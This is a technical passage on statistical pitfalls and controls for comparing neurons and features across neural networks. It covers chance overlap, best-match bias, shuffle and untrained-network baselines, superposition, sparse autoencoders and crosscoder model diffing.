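Suppose an analyst has matched two layers of 256 neurons one to one and picked the top 26 in each. If the two selections are unrelated, each of the first network's 26 neurons has a 26 in 256 chance of being in the second network's set. The expected number of shared neurons is

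k²/N = 26²/256 ≈ 2.6

This gives a Jaccard overlap of about 2.6/(52 − 2.6) = 0.05. If each set contains a proportion p of the neurons, the overlap expected by chance is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 for the top 1 percent and 0.33 for the top half.

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing exactly c neurons:

P(c) = C(k, c) · C(N − k, k − c) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up the probabilities for c and everything above it gives a test of the observed overlap:

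| Shared neurons | Jaccard overlap | Probability of at least this many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 26% |
| 6 | 0.13 | 3.4% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.004% |

An overlap of 0.13 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though 20 of the 26 neurons in each set aren't in the other. A low probability of getting the overlap by chance is evidence that the networks share something, but it doesn't show how much they share.

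The test assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, which is often false when the analyst ranks several layers together. For example, if two networks each have ten layers of 256 neurons and the analyst keeps the top 260 of 2,560 in each, random selection would give 26 shared neurons and an overlap of 0.05. But if late layers have higher scores, both selections might fall entirely in the last two layers, with 130 neurons in each. Chance alone would then give 2 · 130²/256 = 132 shared neurons and an overlap of 0.34. The analyst can correct for this by calculating the expected number of shared neurons in each layer from how many neurons were selected there in each network, then adding up the results.

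Overlap can also be lower than chance. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons in language models that respond to descriptions of one of five personality traits, such as extraversion. They divided each overlap by its chance value and found that the top 10 percent of neurons for any two traits overlapped far less than random sets would. Some of this separation comes from their selection rule, which favours neurons that respond to one trait and not to the other four, so few neurons can rank highly for two traits.

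### Why a best match always looks good

The score of the best match between unrelated neurons depends on the number of inputs and candidate neurons. For example, an analyst might compare one source neuron with 256 unrelated target neurons using 25 probe images, about as many webcam pictures as Office-31 has per category.

If the activations are normally distributed and the images are independent, the correlation r with one unrelated neuron averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) = 0.20. The quantity

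t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

then follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For r = 0.55 and n = 25, t is 3.16, and an unrelated candidate exceeds this with a probability of about 0.0022. If the candidates are also independent of one another, all 256 stay below 0.55 with a probability of (1 − 0.0022)²⁵⁶ = 0.57. In the other 43 percent of cases, a neuron with no real counterpart gets a best match above 0.55. The expected value of the highest correlation is also around 0.55.

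The same calculation gives the expected best match for other numbers of inputs and candidates. The last column uses the number of MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium.

| Probe inputs | Best of 256 candidates | Best of 98,304 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The bias falls quickly as inputs are added and rises slowly as candidates are added. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a general bound for the highest of M chance scores. If each score has mean μ and its upper tail falls off at least as fast as that of a normal distribution with spread σ, the expected maximum is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. The scores don't have to be independent.

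Real activations can make the bias much worse. Suppose every neuron is active on only one of the 25 images. Two unrelated neurons then have a 1 in 25 chance of being active on the same image, which gives a correlation of 1. Among 256 candidates, about ten would match perfectly by chance. In convolutional networks, counting every position as a separate observation overstates the sample size, because neighbouring positions have similar activations.

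Uncentred cosine similarity is high even before any search. With many inputs, the cosine between two unrelated neurons approaches

E[x]E[y] / √(E[x²]E[y²])

where E stands for the average. If the activations are half-normal, meaning the absolute values of standard normal numbers, their average is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and their average square is 1. The cosine is then 2/π ≈ 0.64. If ReLU instead turns the negative half of the numbers into zeros, it is 1/π ≈ 0.32.

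Ma and colleagues compared neurons by the cosine similarity of their lists of conductance scores. If two neurons nearly always raise the class score, their lists are mostly positive, and a cosine of 0.8 may be due to chance. For half-normal values, the cosine is roughly 0.64 + 0.36r, where r is the correlation between the two lists, so the best of 256 unrelated candidates on 25 images would score above 0.8.

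### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently significant brain activity. They had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking analyses of neural networks in a similar way, by running the whole analysis on networks with random weights.

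The paper tries this on BERT, a language model, with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier learned to tell positive from negative reviews from the activations of each layer, and it did much better than guessing on every layer. But the same procedure worked on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better than these copies. When the classifiers had to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were better. The p-value is

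p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. Twenty of them are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

This control rules out matches that come only from the networks' design and the inputs. For example, two untrained networks can respond similarly to bright images. Dravid and colleagues found very few matches between untrained networks, so design and inputs explain little of their result. In other studies, they can matter a great deal. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares convolutional networks with human brain scans. In the earliest visual areas, an untrained network resembled the brain more than any trained one did. A researcher who looked only at trained networks could easily have attributed the resemblance to training.

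However, beating an untrained network shows only that training produced the match, and any training on photographs might have done so.

### Shuffled inputs

Shuffling the inputs, as Dravid and colleagues did, estimates the best-match bias without assuming a normal distribution:

1. Match the neurons and record a summary, such as the average correlation of the matched pairs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one network, using the same shuffle for all its neurons and layers.
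3. Repeat the entire matching on the shuffled data and record the same summary.
4. Do this a few hundred times and see how often the shuffled summary is at least as high as the real one.

Repeating the search in step 3 is essential. Gröger and colleagues show that correcting each comparison separately and then taking the highest still inflates the result. They also rescale the score so that 0 means chance:

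calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

Here s is the real score, and τ is the level that only 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed. If s is 0.70 and τ is 0.60, the calibrated score is 0.25.

This correction changed a published conclusion about whole layers, that more capable language models resemble vision models more closely. Across 204 pairs of models, Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between language ability and similarity measured by centred kernel alignment. After calibration it fell to 0.45, because capable models tend to be wider and deeper, which raises chance similarity. A different measure, which compares which inputs each model represents as most alike, still gave a correlation of about 0.85 after calibration. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same calibration to all its measures.

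The shuffle has to account for groups in the data. Words from one document resemble each other, as do positions within an image, so the analyst should shuffle whole documents or whole images. If the probe images come from several categories, two neurons that merely respond to bicycles will easily pass the test. Shuffling only within each category tests whether they also respond more strongly to the same bicycles.

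### Held-out inputs and repeated samples

A simpler way to remove best-match bias is to choose matches on one set of inputs and measure their correlation on held-out inputs. The correlation between unrelated neurons then averages zero, no matter how many candidates the search included. But splitting a category of 26 pictures in half leaves only 13 for each step, which makes real matches hard to find.

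Repeating the selection on new samples of inputs, as Méloux and colleagues did, shows how much the choice of inputs matters, but not how much the results vary between training runs. Retraining shows only the variation between runs. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation*, for example, retraining with five random seeds barely changed the similarity scores in a late visual area, with standard deviations of 0.002 or less. But the interval for the difference between the untrained and trained networks, which allows for the choice of images, ran from −0.014 to 0.004. Considering only the variation between seeds would have made the ranking of the networks look much more certain than it was.

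### The same-domain control

To separate the effect of a domain from the effect of training a second network, the analyst trains at least two networks on each domain from different random starts and compares networks within each domain as well as across domains. None of the controls so far separates these two effects.

*Individual differences among deep neural network models* found that image classifiers differing only in their random seed had significantly different internal representations. The differences were comparable in size to those from training on images with different statistics. Retraining can also change how well a model performs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and measured accuracy on the same 1,000 questions each time. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error expected for that number of questions.

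For individual neurons, the best evidence comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took five GPT-2 Medium models with different random seeds and the same training data, and ran 100 million tokens through them. For each neuron in the first model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted a baseline, replacing the other model's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer:

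excess correlation = average over models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

This baseline is stricter than shuffling because the mixtures still respond to the same inputs. It tests whether a neuron matches another *neuron* better than it matches an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) had an excess above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4 percent in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues note that there is no principled threshold, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same threshold to track such neurons during training.

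By this standard, nearly 99 percent of a GPT-2 Medium model's neurons have no counterpart in a model trained on the same text. So if two language models trained on different domains shared 1 percent of their neurons, it would be wrong to conclude that the difference in domain caused the other 99 percent to differ.

Let J be the Jaccard overlap of two networks' top-k sets, and call 1 − J their difference. With networks A and A′ from one domain and B and B′ from the other, the domain effect is the cross-domain difference beyond the same-domain one:

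domain effect = (1 − J_AB) − ½[(1 − J_AA′) + (1 − J_BB′)]

Suppose the two same-domain overlaps are 0.30 and 0.26, and the cross-domain overlap is 0.22. Networks trained on different domains then differ by 0.78, but networks trained on the same domain differ by 0.72 on average, so the domain effect is only 0.06. All the comparisons need the same probe inputs, the same matching method and training sets of similar size. If the same-domain overlap is itself close to chance, as it may be for single neurons in language models, the method can't detect a domain effect.

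Two networks per domain are too few to test whether an effect of 0.06 is real. To run such a test, the analyst can shuffle the domain labels among the networks and recompute the effect each time. With three networks per domain, there are only 10 ways to divide them into two equal groups, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. Four per domain give 35 ways and a minimum of 0.03, and five give 126 ways and a minimum of 0.008.

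For fine-tuned networks, the equivalent is the control suggested above for Office-31, a second copy fine-tuned on new Amazon photographs. Fine-tuning this copy takes much less compute than training a network from random weights.

### A noise floor for an edited model

When one network is an altered copy of another, inputs that the alteration should not affect can serve as a control. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) used such controls to find the parts of Gemma-2-2B that change when someone edits a single fact in its weights, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The paper described the model's computation as a graph of features obtained with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A feature "appeared" if it was inactive on the prompt before the edit and active afterwards.

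Across 500 edits, 94 percent of the features in the edited model's graph seemed to have appeared, and 27 percent of those in the original graph seemed to have disappeared. It is hard to believe that one fact involves nearly all of them. Friedman and Song therefore ran both models on neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other things in Paris. The edit should leave these answers alone, so any change in activation there is a side effect. They set a noise floor at the 99th percentile of these changes and counted only features that moved further on the edited prompt:

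| | Share of the graph | Share above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared, or increased by more than the floor | 94.4% | 14.0% |
| Disappeared, or decreased by more than the floor | 27.2% | 3.2% |

The floor was set so that only about 1 percent of the changes on neighbourhood prompts exceed it, which means 14 percent is far more than side effects of that size would produce. The features that passed were also two to three times as common among the features with the most influence on the new answer as in the whole graph.

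Even so, 14 percent may be too high. The transcoder was trained on the unedited model, and after the edit it described the computation much less accurately on edited prompts but about as well as before on neighbourhood prompts. Some features may therefore have changed because the transcoder no longer fitted the model, and the floor can't correct for an error that occurs only on edited prompts. Friedman and Song also say they did not tune the percentile systematically.

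The same approach would suit Office-31. An analyst could fine-tune the source network on webcam pictures of the other 30 categories, leaving out calculators, and then measure how much neurons change on Amazon photographs of calculators. This gives a baseline for how much neurons change without a direct reason. The baseline is rough, because some features learned from the webcam pictures may also help with calculators.

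### Domain overlap inside a single network

If an analyst scores each network on its own domain, the difference in inputs alone can lower the overlap, and two recent studies suggest this effect can be very large.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined six models whose layers contain many alternative MLPs, or experts. They collected nine groups of 128 documents, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and split each group in half. They scored each neuron's importance by combining its activation, the size of its writing weights and how strongly the model relies on its expert for each token. To compare two samples of text, they took the top 1 percent of neurons in every layer for each sample and measured the share of one set that was also in the other.

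| Sets compared | Shared neurons | Equivalent Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one domain | 51–68% | 0.34–0.52 |
| Two different domains | 8–13% | 0.04–0.07 |
| Random selection | 1% | 0.005 |

Each comparison is within one network with fixed weights. If an analyst scored one copy of a model on mathematics and an identical copy on medicine, the two copies would probably share only about a tenth of their top neurons. Low overlap between two networks, each scored on its own domain, is therefore very weak evidence that the networks differ.

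Random selection is also too easy a baseline here, because the top neurons cluster in a few experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top 6.25 percent of neurons for two halves of a domain overlapped by 66 percent. Random sets with the same number of neurons from each expert as the real sets would overlap by 38 percent. So more than half of the overlap could come from both sets drawing on the same experts, and the rest must come from the particular neurons they share within those experts.

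Domains can also differ in format as well as subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary text with multiple-choice questions from the same category, the top sets shared only 35 percent of their neurons on average, compared with more than 60 percent within one format. If the source data were textbooks and the target data were exam questions, an effect of format could be mistaken for an effect of subject. Within one format, same-domain overlap still exceeded cross-domain overlap by at least 40 percentage points, so format doesn't explain the main result.

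The study also tests whether each expert contains unusually many neurons specific to each domain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this requires 9 · 48 · 128 = 55,296 hypergeometric tests, so a 5 percent threshold could produce about 2,800 false findings. Zhou and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold to limit the expected share of false findings among the results that pass.

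In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with an importance score based on gradients. They compared the top 0.1 percent of neurons for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Averaged over six models, the overlap was 12.9 percent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. Even 3.0 percent is dozens of times higher than the overlap between random sets of that size.

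Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, which could have produced the pattern without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a useful control because it learned the relevant vocabulary from its training text but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

### Why a neuron may have no match

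If an important neuron in the target network has no important counterpart in the source network, the target domain may have produced a new feature, but there are at least four other explanations. The table lists the easiest to check first.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Its partner ranks too low | Look up the partner's rank in the full list | The partner is just outside the top-k set |
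| The probe inputs never activate it or its partner | Count the inputs on which each neuron is active, and add inputs from both domains | A partner appears on the wider set |
| The other network splits the feature across several neurons | Predict its activation from several neurons at once, on held-out inputs | Together they predict it well, but none does alone |
| It depends on the random start | Look for it in other networks trained on the target domain | Most of them lack it too |
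| It is a new feature of the target domain | Look for it in several networks from each domain | It recurs in target networks and is missing from source networks |

More than one explanation can apply to the same neuron, and a positive result for one of the first four doesn't rule out a domain effect. For example, a partner may have dropped from 5th to 40th place *because* the domain changed. That would be a change in how much the network uses a feature, not a new feature.

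The check for split features can show a good fit by chance. If an analyst predicts a neuron's activation from p unrelated neurons on n inputs, the regression still explains p/(n − 1) of the variation on average. With 10 neurons and 25 images, that is 42 percent. Choosing the best 10 out of 256 neurons would push it much higher, so the analyst has to measure the fit on new images.

Correlating neurons within the same network, as Li and colleagues did, also helps. If an unmatched neuron has a near-duplicate in its own layer, and the duplicate has a good match, the neuron probably went unmatched only because one-to-one assignment left no partner for it.

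Splitting is unlikely to explain every unmatched neuron. *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* reviews comparisons of image classifiers that differ only in their random initialization. It concludes that their representations remain largely different even when one neuron can correspond to several, and that the differences are larger in deeper layers.

Some differences between language models trained from different random starts disappear after a rotation of the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested this on copies of Pythia-70m with different seeds. It trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and checked whether the same features were active on the same text in the others. Depending on the place in the network, between 0 and 8 percent of the features had a correlation above 0.5. After the best rotation, the share rose to between 15 and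 51 percent. A feature that seems to be missing from a residual stream may therefore be present but point in a different direction. This doesn't apply to individual MLP neurons, whose activations stay the same when the stream rotates.

The last check, for a new feature, depends on how consistently neurons recur. Gurnee and colleagues found that, for neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5, the correlation with the best match was only about 0.1 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. A neuron with a counterpart in one network from its own domain will therefore usually have one in the others, so finding no counterpart in several networks from another domain is evidence that the feature is new.

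If the analyst checks enough neurons, some can still match the expected pattern by chance. Suppose there are two domains with five networks each, and a feature appears in five of the ten networks for reasons unrelated to domain. The probability that those five are exactly the networks trained on the target domain is 1 in 252. In a layer with 256 such features, we'd expect about one to look perfectly specific to the target domain.

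## Comparing features when one neuron carries several

An important neuron in one network can lack a match in another because the other network spreads the same feature over several neurons. This may be very common, because networks appear to represent many more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Networks can do this if each feature is active on only a few inputs, so that features sharing neurons rarely interfere. If two networks have the same features but spread them over their neurons differently, comparing individual neurons makes the networks look less alike than they are.

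### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features: wheels, keypads and handles. The table gives each neuron's activation when one feature is present at strength 1. For simplicity, these neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative.

| Feature | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Keypad | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.97, 0.26) |
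| Handle | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0.26, −0.97) |

A later layer can detect wheels in the first network by multiplying the two activations by 1 and 0, adding the products and applying ReLU. A wheel gives 1, while a keypad or a handle gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. If a wheel and a keypad appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the wheel and keypad detectors each give 0.5 instead of 1. This interference does little harm if the two rarely occur together.

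The second network has the same three directions, turned by 45 degrees, so its detectors work as well as the first network's. But if the features are equally common, every neuron in one network has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every neuron in the other, so no neuron has an exact counterpart even though the features are identical.

### How mixing lowers the correlation

Let z₁ to zₙ be n uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1. A neuron in the source network responds only to the first feature, so its activation is z₁. A neuron in the target network mixes all n equally:

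y = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)/√n

Dividing by √n gives y a variance of 1 as well. Only z₁ occurs in both activations, so their covariance and correlation are both 1/√n. The correlation is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three, 0.50 for four and 0.32 for ten. More generally, if one neuron mixes p features equally, the other mixes q equally, and they share s features, the correlation is s/√(pq).

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, which derives the 1/√n result, also considers two networks that mix features in pairs. One combines features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other combines 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. A neuron in one network then shares at most one feature with any neuron in the other, and no correlation between them is higher than 0.5.

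Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly 99 percent of GPT-2 Medium's neurons have no counterpart in a model with another random seed. However, a neuron with a single feature would not exceed their threshold of 0.5 for a match if its best counterpart mixed four or more features equally. Some of the unmatched neurons may therefore carry features that the other models also have.

### Separating the features again

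A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It approximates a layer's activations h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its activation, which a small encoder network computes from h. A standard version learns the encoder and the dictionary by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that keeps most features inactive on any one input. The TopK version keeps only the k highest activations instead of using a penalty. In the example above, an ideal dictionary would contain the three directions in the table, and the two networks' wheel features would be active on the same inputs.

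*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* tested whether this helps with matching, using small models that compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each feature was active on 10 percent of inputs. The paper trained two models of each size from different random starts, and their weights mixed the features they shared in different ways. It then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and compared the two models' soft-matching score on autoencoder features with their score on neurons.

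The score rose sharply with 16 and 32 neurons, approaching 1 with 32, but fell with 8. It probably fell because the two smallest models had room for few features and had learned different ones. If so, the lower score may be the more accurate of the two, because neurons that carry several features can correlate moderately even when the networks share little.

The same test gave less consistent results on ImageNet classifiers. For two vision transformers trained from different random starts, matching features instead of neurons raised the score in a middle layer and more so in a deep one. For two ResNet-50s, it raised the score in the deep layer but lowered it in the middle layer. Neurons in the middle of a ResNet may already carry mostly one feature each, in which case the autoencoder adds errors and has little to separate. Nobody knows the true features of these classifiers, so the autoencoders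 may also have raised the scores by introducing features that the classifiers don't have.

### Centred kernel alignment under superposition

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole layers and never pairs neurons, so it might seem immune to this problem. In its linear form, it works as follows:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks. For each network, record a matrix Y with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, and subtract each neuron's average.
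2. Compute K = YᵀY. Each entry of K measures how similar the layer's responses to two inputs are.
3. Compare the two tables K_a and K_b:

CKA = Tr(K_aK_b) / √(Tr(K_a²) · Tr(K_b²))

Tr(K_aK_b) is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries, so CKA is the cosine similarity of the tables. Reordering or rotating a layer's neurons doesn't change K, so the two networks with wheels, keypads and handles have a CKA of 1.

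Most rearrangements of features are not rotations, however. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write a layer's activations as y = Az, where z lists n features and A mixes them into m neurons, with m smaller than n. For many inputs, they prove that

CKA ≈ Tr(G_aG_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) · Tr(G_b²)), with G = AᵀA

The entries of G measure how much each pair of features overlaps in the neurons. The formula no longer contains the features themselves, so two networks with identical features get a low score if they arrange those features differently across their neurons. If each network's mixing weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the score is about m/(m + n + 1) for m neurons and n features. With 1,000 features, that is 0.33 for 500 neurons and 0.09 for 100.

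The same calculation also applies to networks that share only some features. If each network has l features and shares a proportion u of them with the other, the score is about u · m/(m + l + 1).

| | Neurons | Features in each network | Features shared | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Second pair | 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.17 |

The pair that shares half its features scores almost twice as high as the pair that shares all of them. Liu and colleagues also found such reversals in simulations. In the simplest case, a same-domain control can correct for this. Two networks of 500 neurons with identical features would score 0.33, and dividing the first pair's score of 0.17 by 0.33 recovers its overlap of one half.

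The general formula assumes that activations are a linear mixture of uncorrelated features with zero mean and equal variance. Real features often occur together, as wheels and handlebars do. The figures in the table also assume that the two networks arrange their features independently. This assumption is close to a worst case and doesn't hold for a fine-tuned network that inherited most of its source's arrangement. Part of the gap between fine-tuned and independent networks in Neyshabur and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments could therefore reflect how the networks arrange their features rather than which features they have.

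In simulations, sparse autoencoders recovered much of the lost similarity, as long as few features were active at once. Liu and colleagues also compared pairs of pretrained vision models, including DINO and CLIP. One model's dictionary features usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's neurons did. But they had trained the two autoencoders jointly, with an objective that rewarded predicting the other model's activations, so some of this improvement came from the objective itself.

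### Matching two separate dictionaries

The most direct way to compare features is to train a sparse autoencoder on each network, then match the two dictionaries. If one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the analyst can compare decoder vectors. Independently trained networks have unrelated coordinates, so the analyst has to compare when their features are active instead.

A dictionary's features have no fixed order, so matching them raises the same problems as matching neurons. It also adds a new one, because two dictionaries trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder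 weights and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42 percent of the features were shared. In a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had a clear meaning, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

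These figures compare dictionaries trained on the same network. If the dictionaries of two different networks share 35 percent of their features, the baseline is the roughly 42 percent shared by two dictionaries of one network, not 100 percent. An analyst can measure this baseline by training a second dictionary on each network.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, counting a match when another autoencoder had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. Features reappeared about 75 percent of the time on average, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. This test is looser than the previous one because it ignores the encoder, and the model is different,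 so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Removing the unstable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words, while stable features more often responded to phrases or broader meanings. Taken together, each run's unstable features spanned nearly the same directions as those of other runs, which suggests that the runs divided the same region of the activations differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most, and these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries. An analyst could train several dictionaries per network and compare only the features that recur.

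Agreement between dictionaries can be misleading, since two that start from the same random numbers may keep similar features for that reason alone. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of an earlier method, archetypal autoencoders, to this kind of shared initialization. It also presents a training method that makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike.

When networks are fine-tuned from the same model, a comparison can use that shared starting point. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, trains a dictionary on the original model and then fine-tunes the dictionary too. Each feature keeps its index, so the analyst can look at how it changed.

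### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary for both networks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. The encoder reads the activations of networks A and B on the same input and computes one list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + c)

Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each network, so it can point in different directions in the two. The networks can even differ in width. Training minimises

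‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The lengths of the two decoder vectors then show how much each network uses the feature:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to A, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 means A and B share it.

The penalty produces exclusive features because it adds the lengths of the two vectors instead of treating them as one combined vector. Suppose a feature has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. The short vector adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths, but would add only 0.005 to the length of the combined vector, √(1² + 0.1²). With the sum, shrinking a vector to zero lowers the total loss unless the vector clearly improves the reconstruction.

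Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The features fell into three clear groups by their ratio, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each version and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both versions. A few thousand shared features had unrelated or opposed directions, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. The researchers couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

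### How the penalty makes shared features look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can hide a feature that both models have.

Complete shrinkage occurs when a feature contributes less to one model than to the other and the penalty reduces its decoder length in the weaker model to zero. If a feature is active with strength 1 and contributes an amount c to a model's activations, the loss for that model is (c − d)² + λd, where d is the feature's decoder length and λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at d = c − λ/2, or at d = 0 if c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.6, a feature that contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 0.7 and 0. It therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at 30 percent of the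 strength.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models. One feature with a decoder length of 1 in both models adds a penalty of 2λ when active. Two exclusive features, each with length 1 in one model, together add the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't discourage the duplicate.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that seems exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits each model's activations:

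β_base = argmin over β of Σₓ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

They compute β_chat the same way. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a feature that both models have equally. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error shows whether decoupling or shrinkage occurred. The missing feature appears in the reconstruction if the problem is decoupling and in the error if it is shrinkage.

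In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed this test. A crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest activations in each batch of inputs, had almost none of these errors. This rule doesn't penalize decoder vectors for their length, and a duplicate feature takes a place that another feature could fill. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medical knowledge, which is closer to a change of domain than chat training is.

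A feature that really is exclusive to one model may still have little to do with the subject matter of that model's domain. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 percent of the features exclusive to the chat model were mainly active on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Comparing a model trained on textbooks with one trained on dialogues could easily reveal similar features.

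### How the joint objective favours shared features

Crosscoders also make the opposite error. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature is penalized for both models but also reduces the reconstruction error in both. If a feature's benefit exceeds its penalty, sharing doubles the net benefit. When the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, training therefore fills it with shared features first.

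An exclusive feature is then worth including in the dictionary only if it is active more often, which it achieves by combining several unrelated concepts. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this difference in artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024. It disappeared with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096. To counter the problem, they require a small group of features to be shared and reduce the penalty on that group to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual value. These features represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room in the dictionary for exclusive features.

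Some newer crosscoders represent each feature with a block of several numbers instead of one number. According to *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), such a crosscoder often put a feature that only network A had and a feature that only network B had into the same block. The block would then look shared, although the two features are unrelated. Ordinary crosscoders don't have this particular problem, because each feature has only one activation for both networks.

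#### A mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one

The three clear groups don't always appear. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two small language models, one mixture-of-experts and one dense, from scratch on the same scientific papers, code and stories. An ordinary crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though each feature's two decoder vectors were nearly at right angles.

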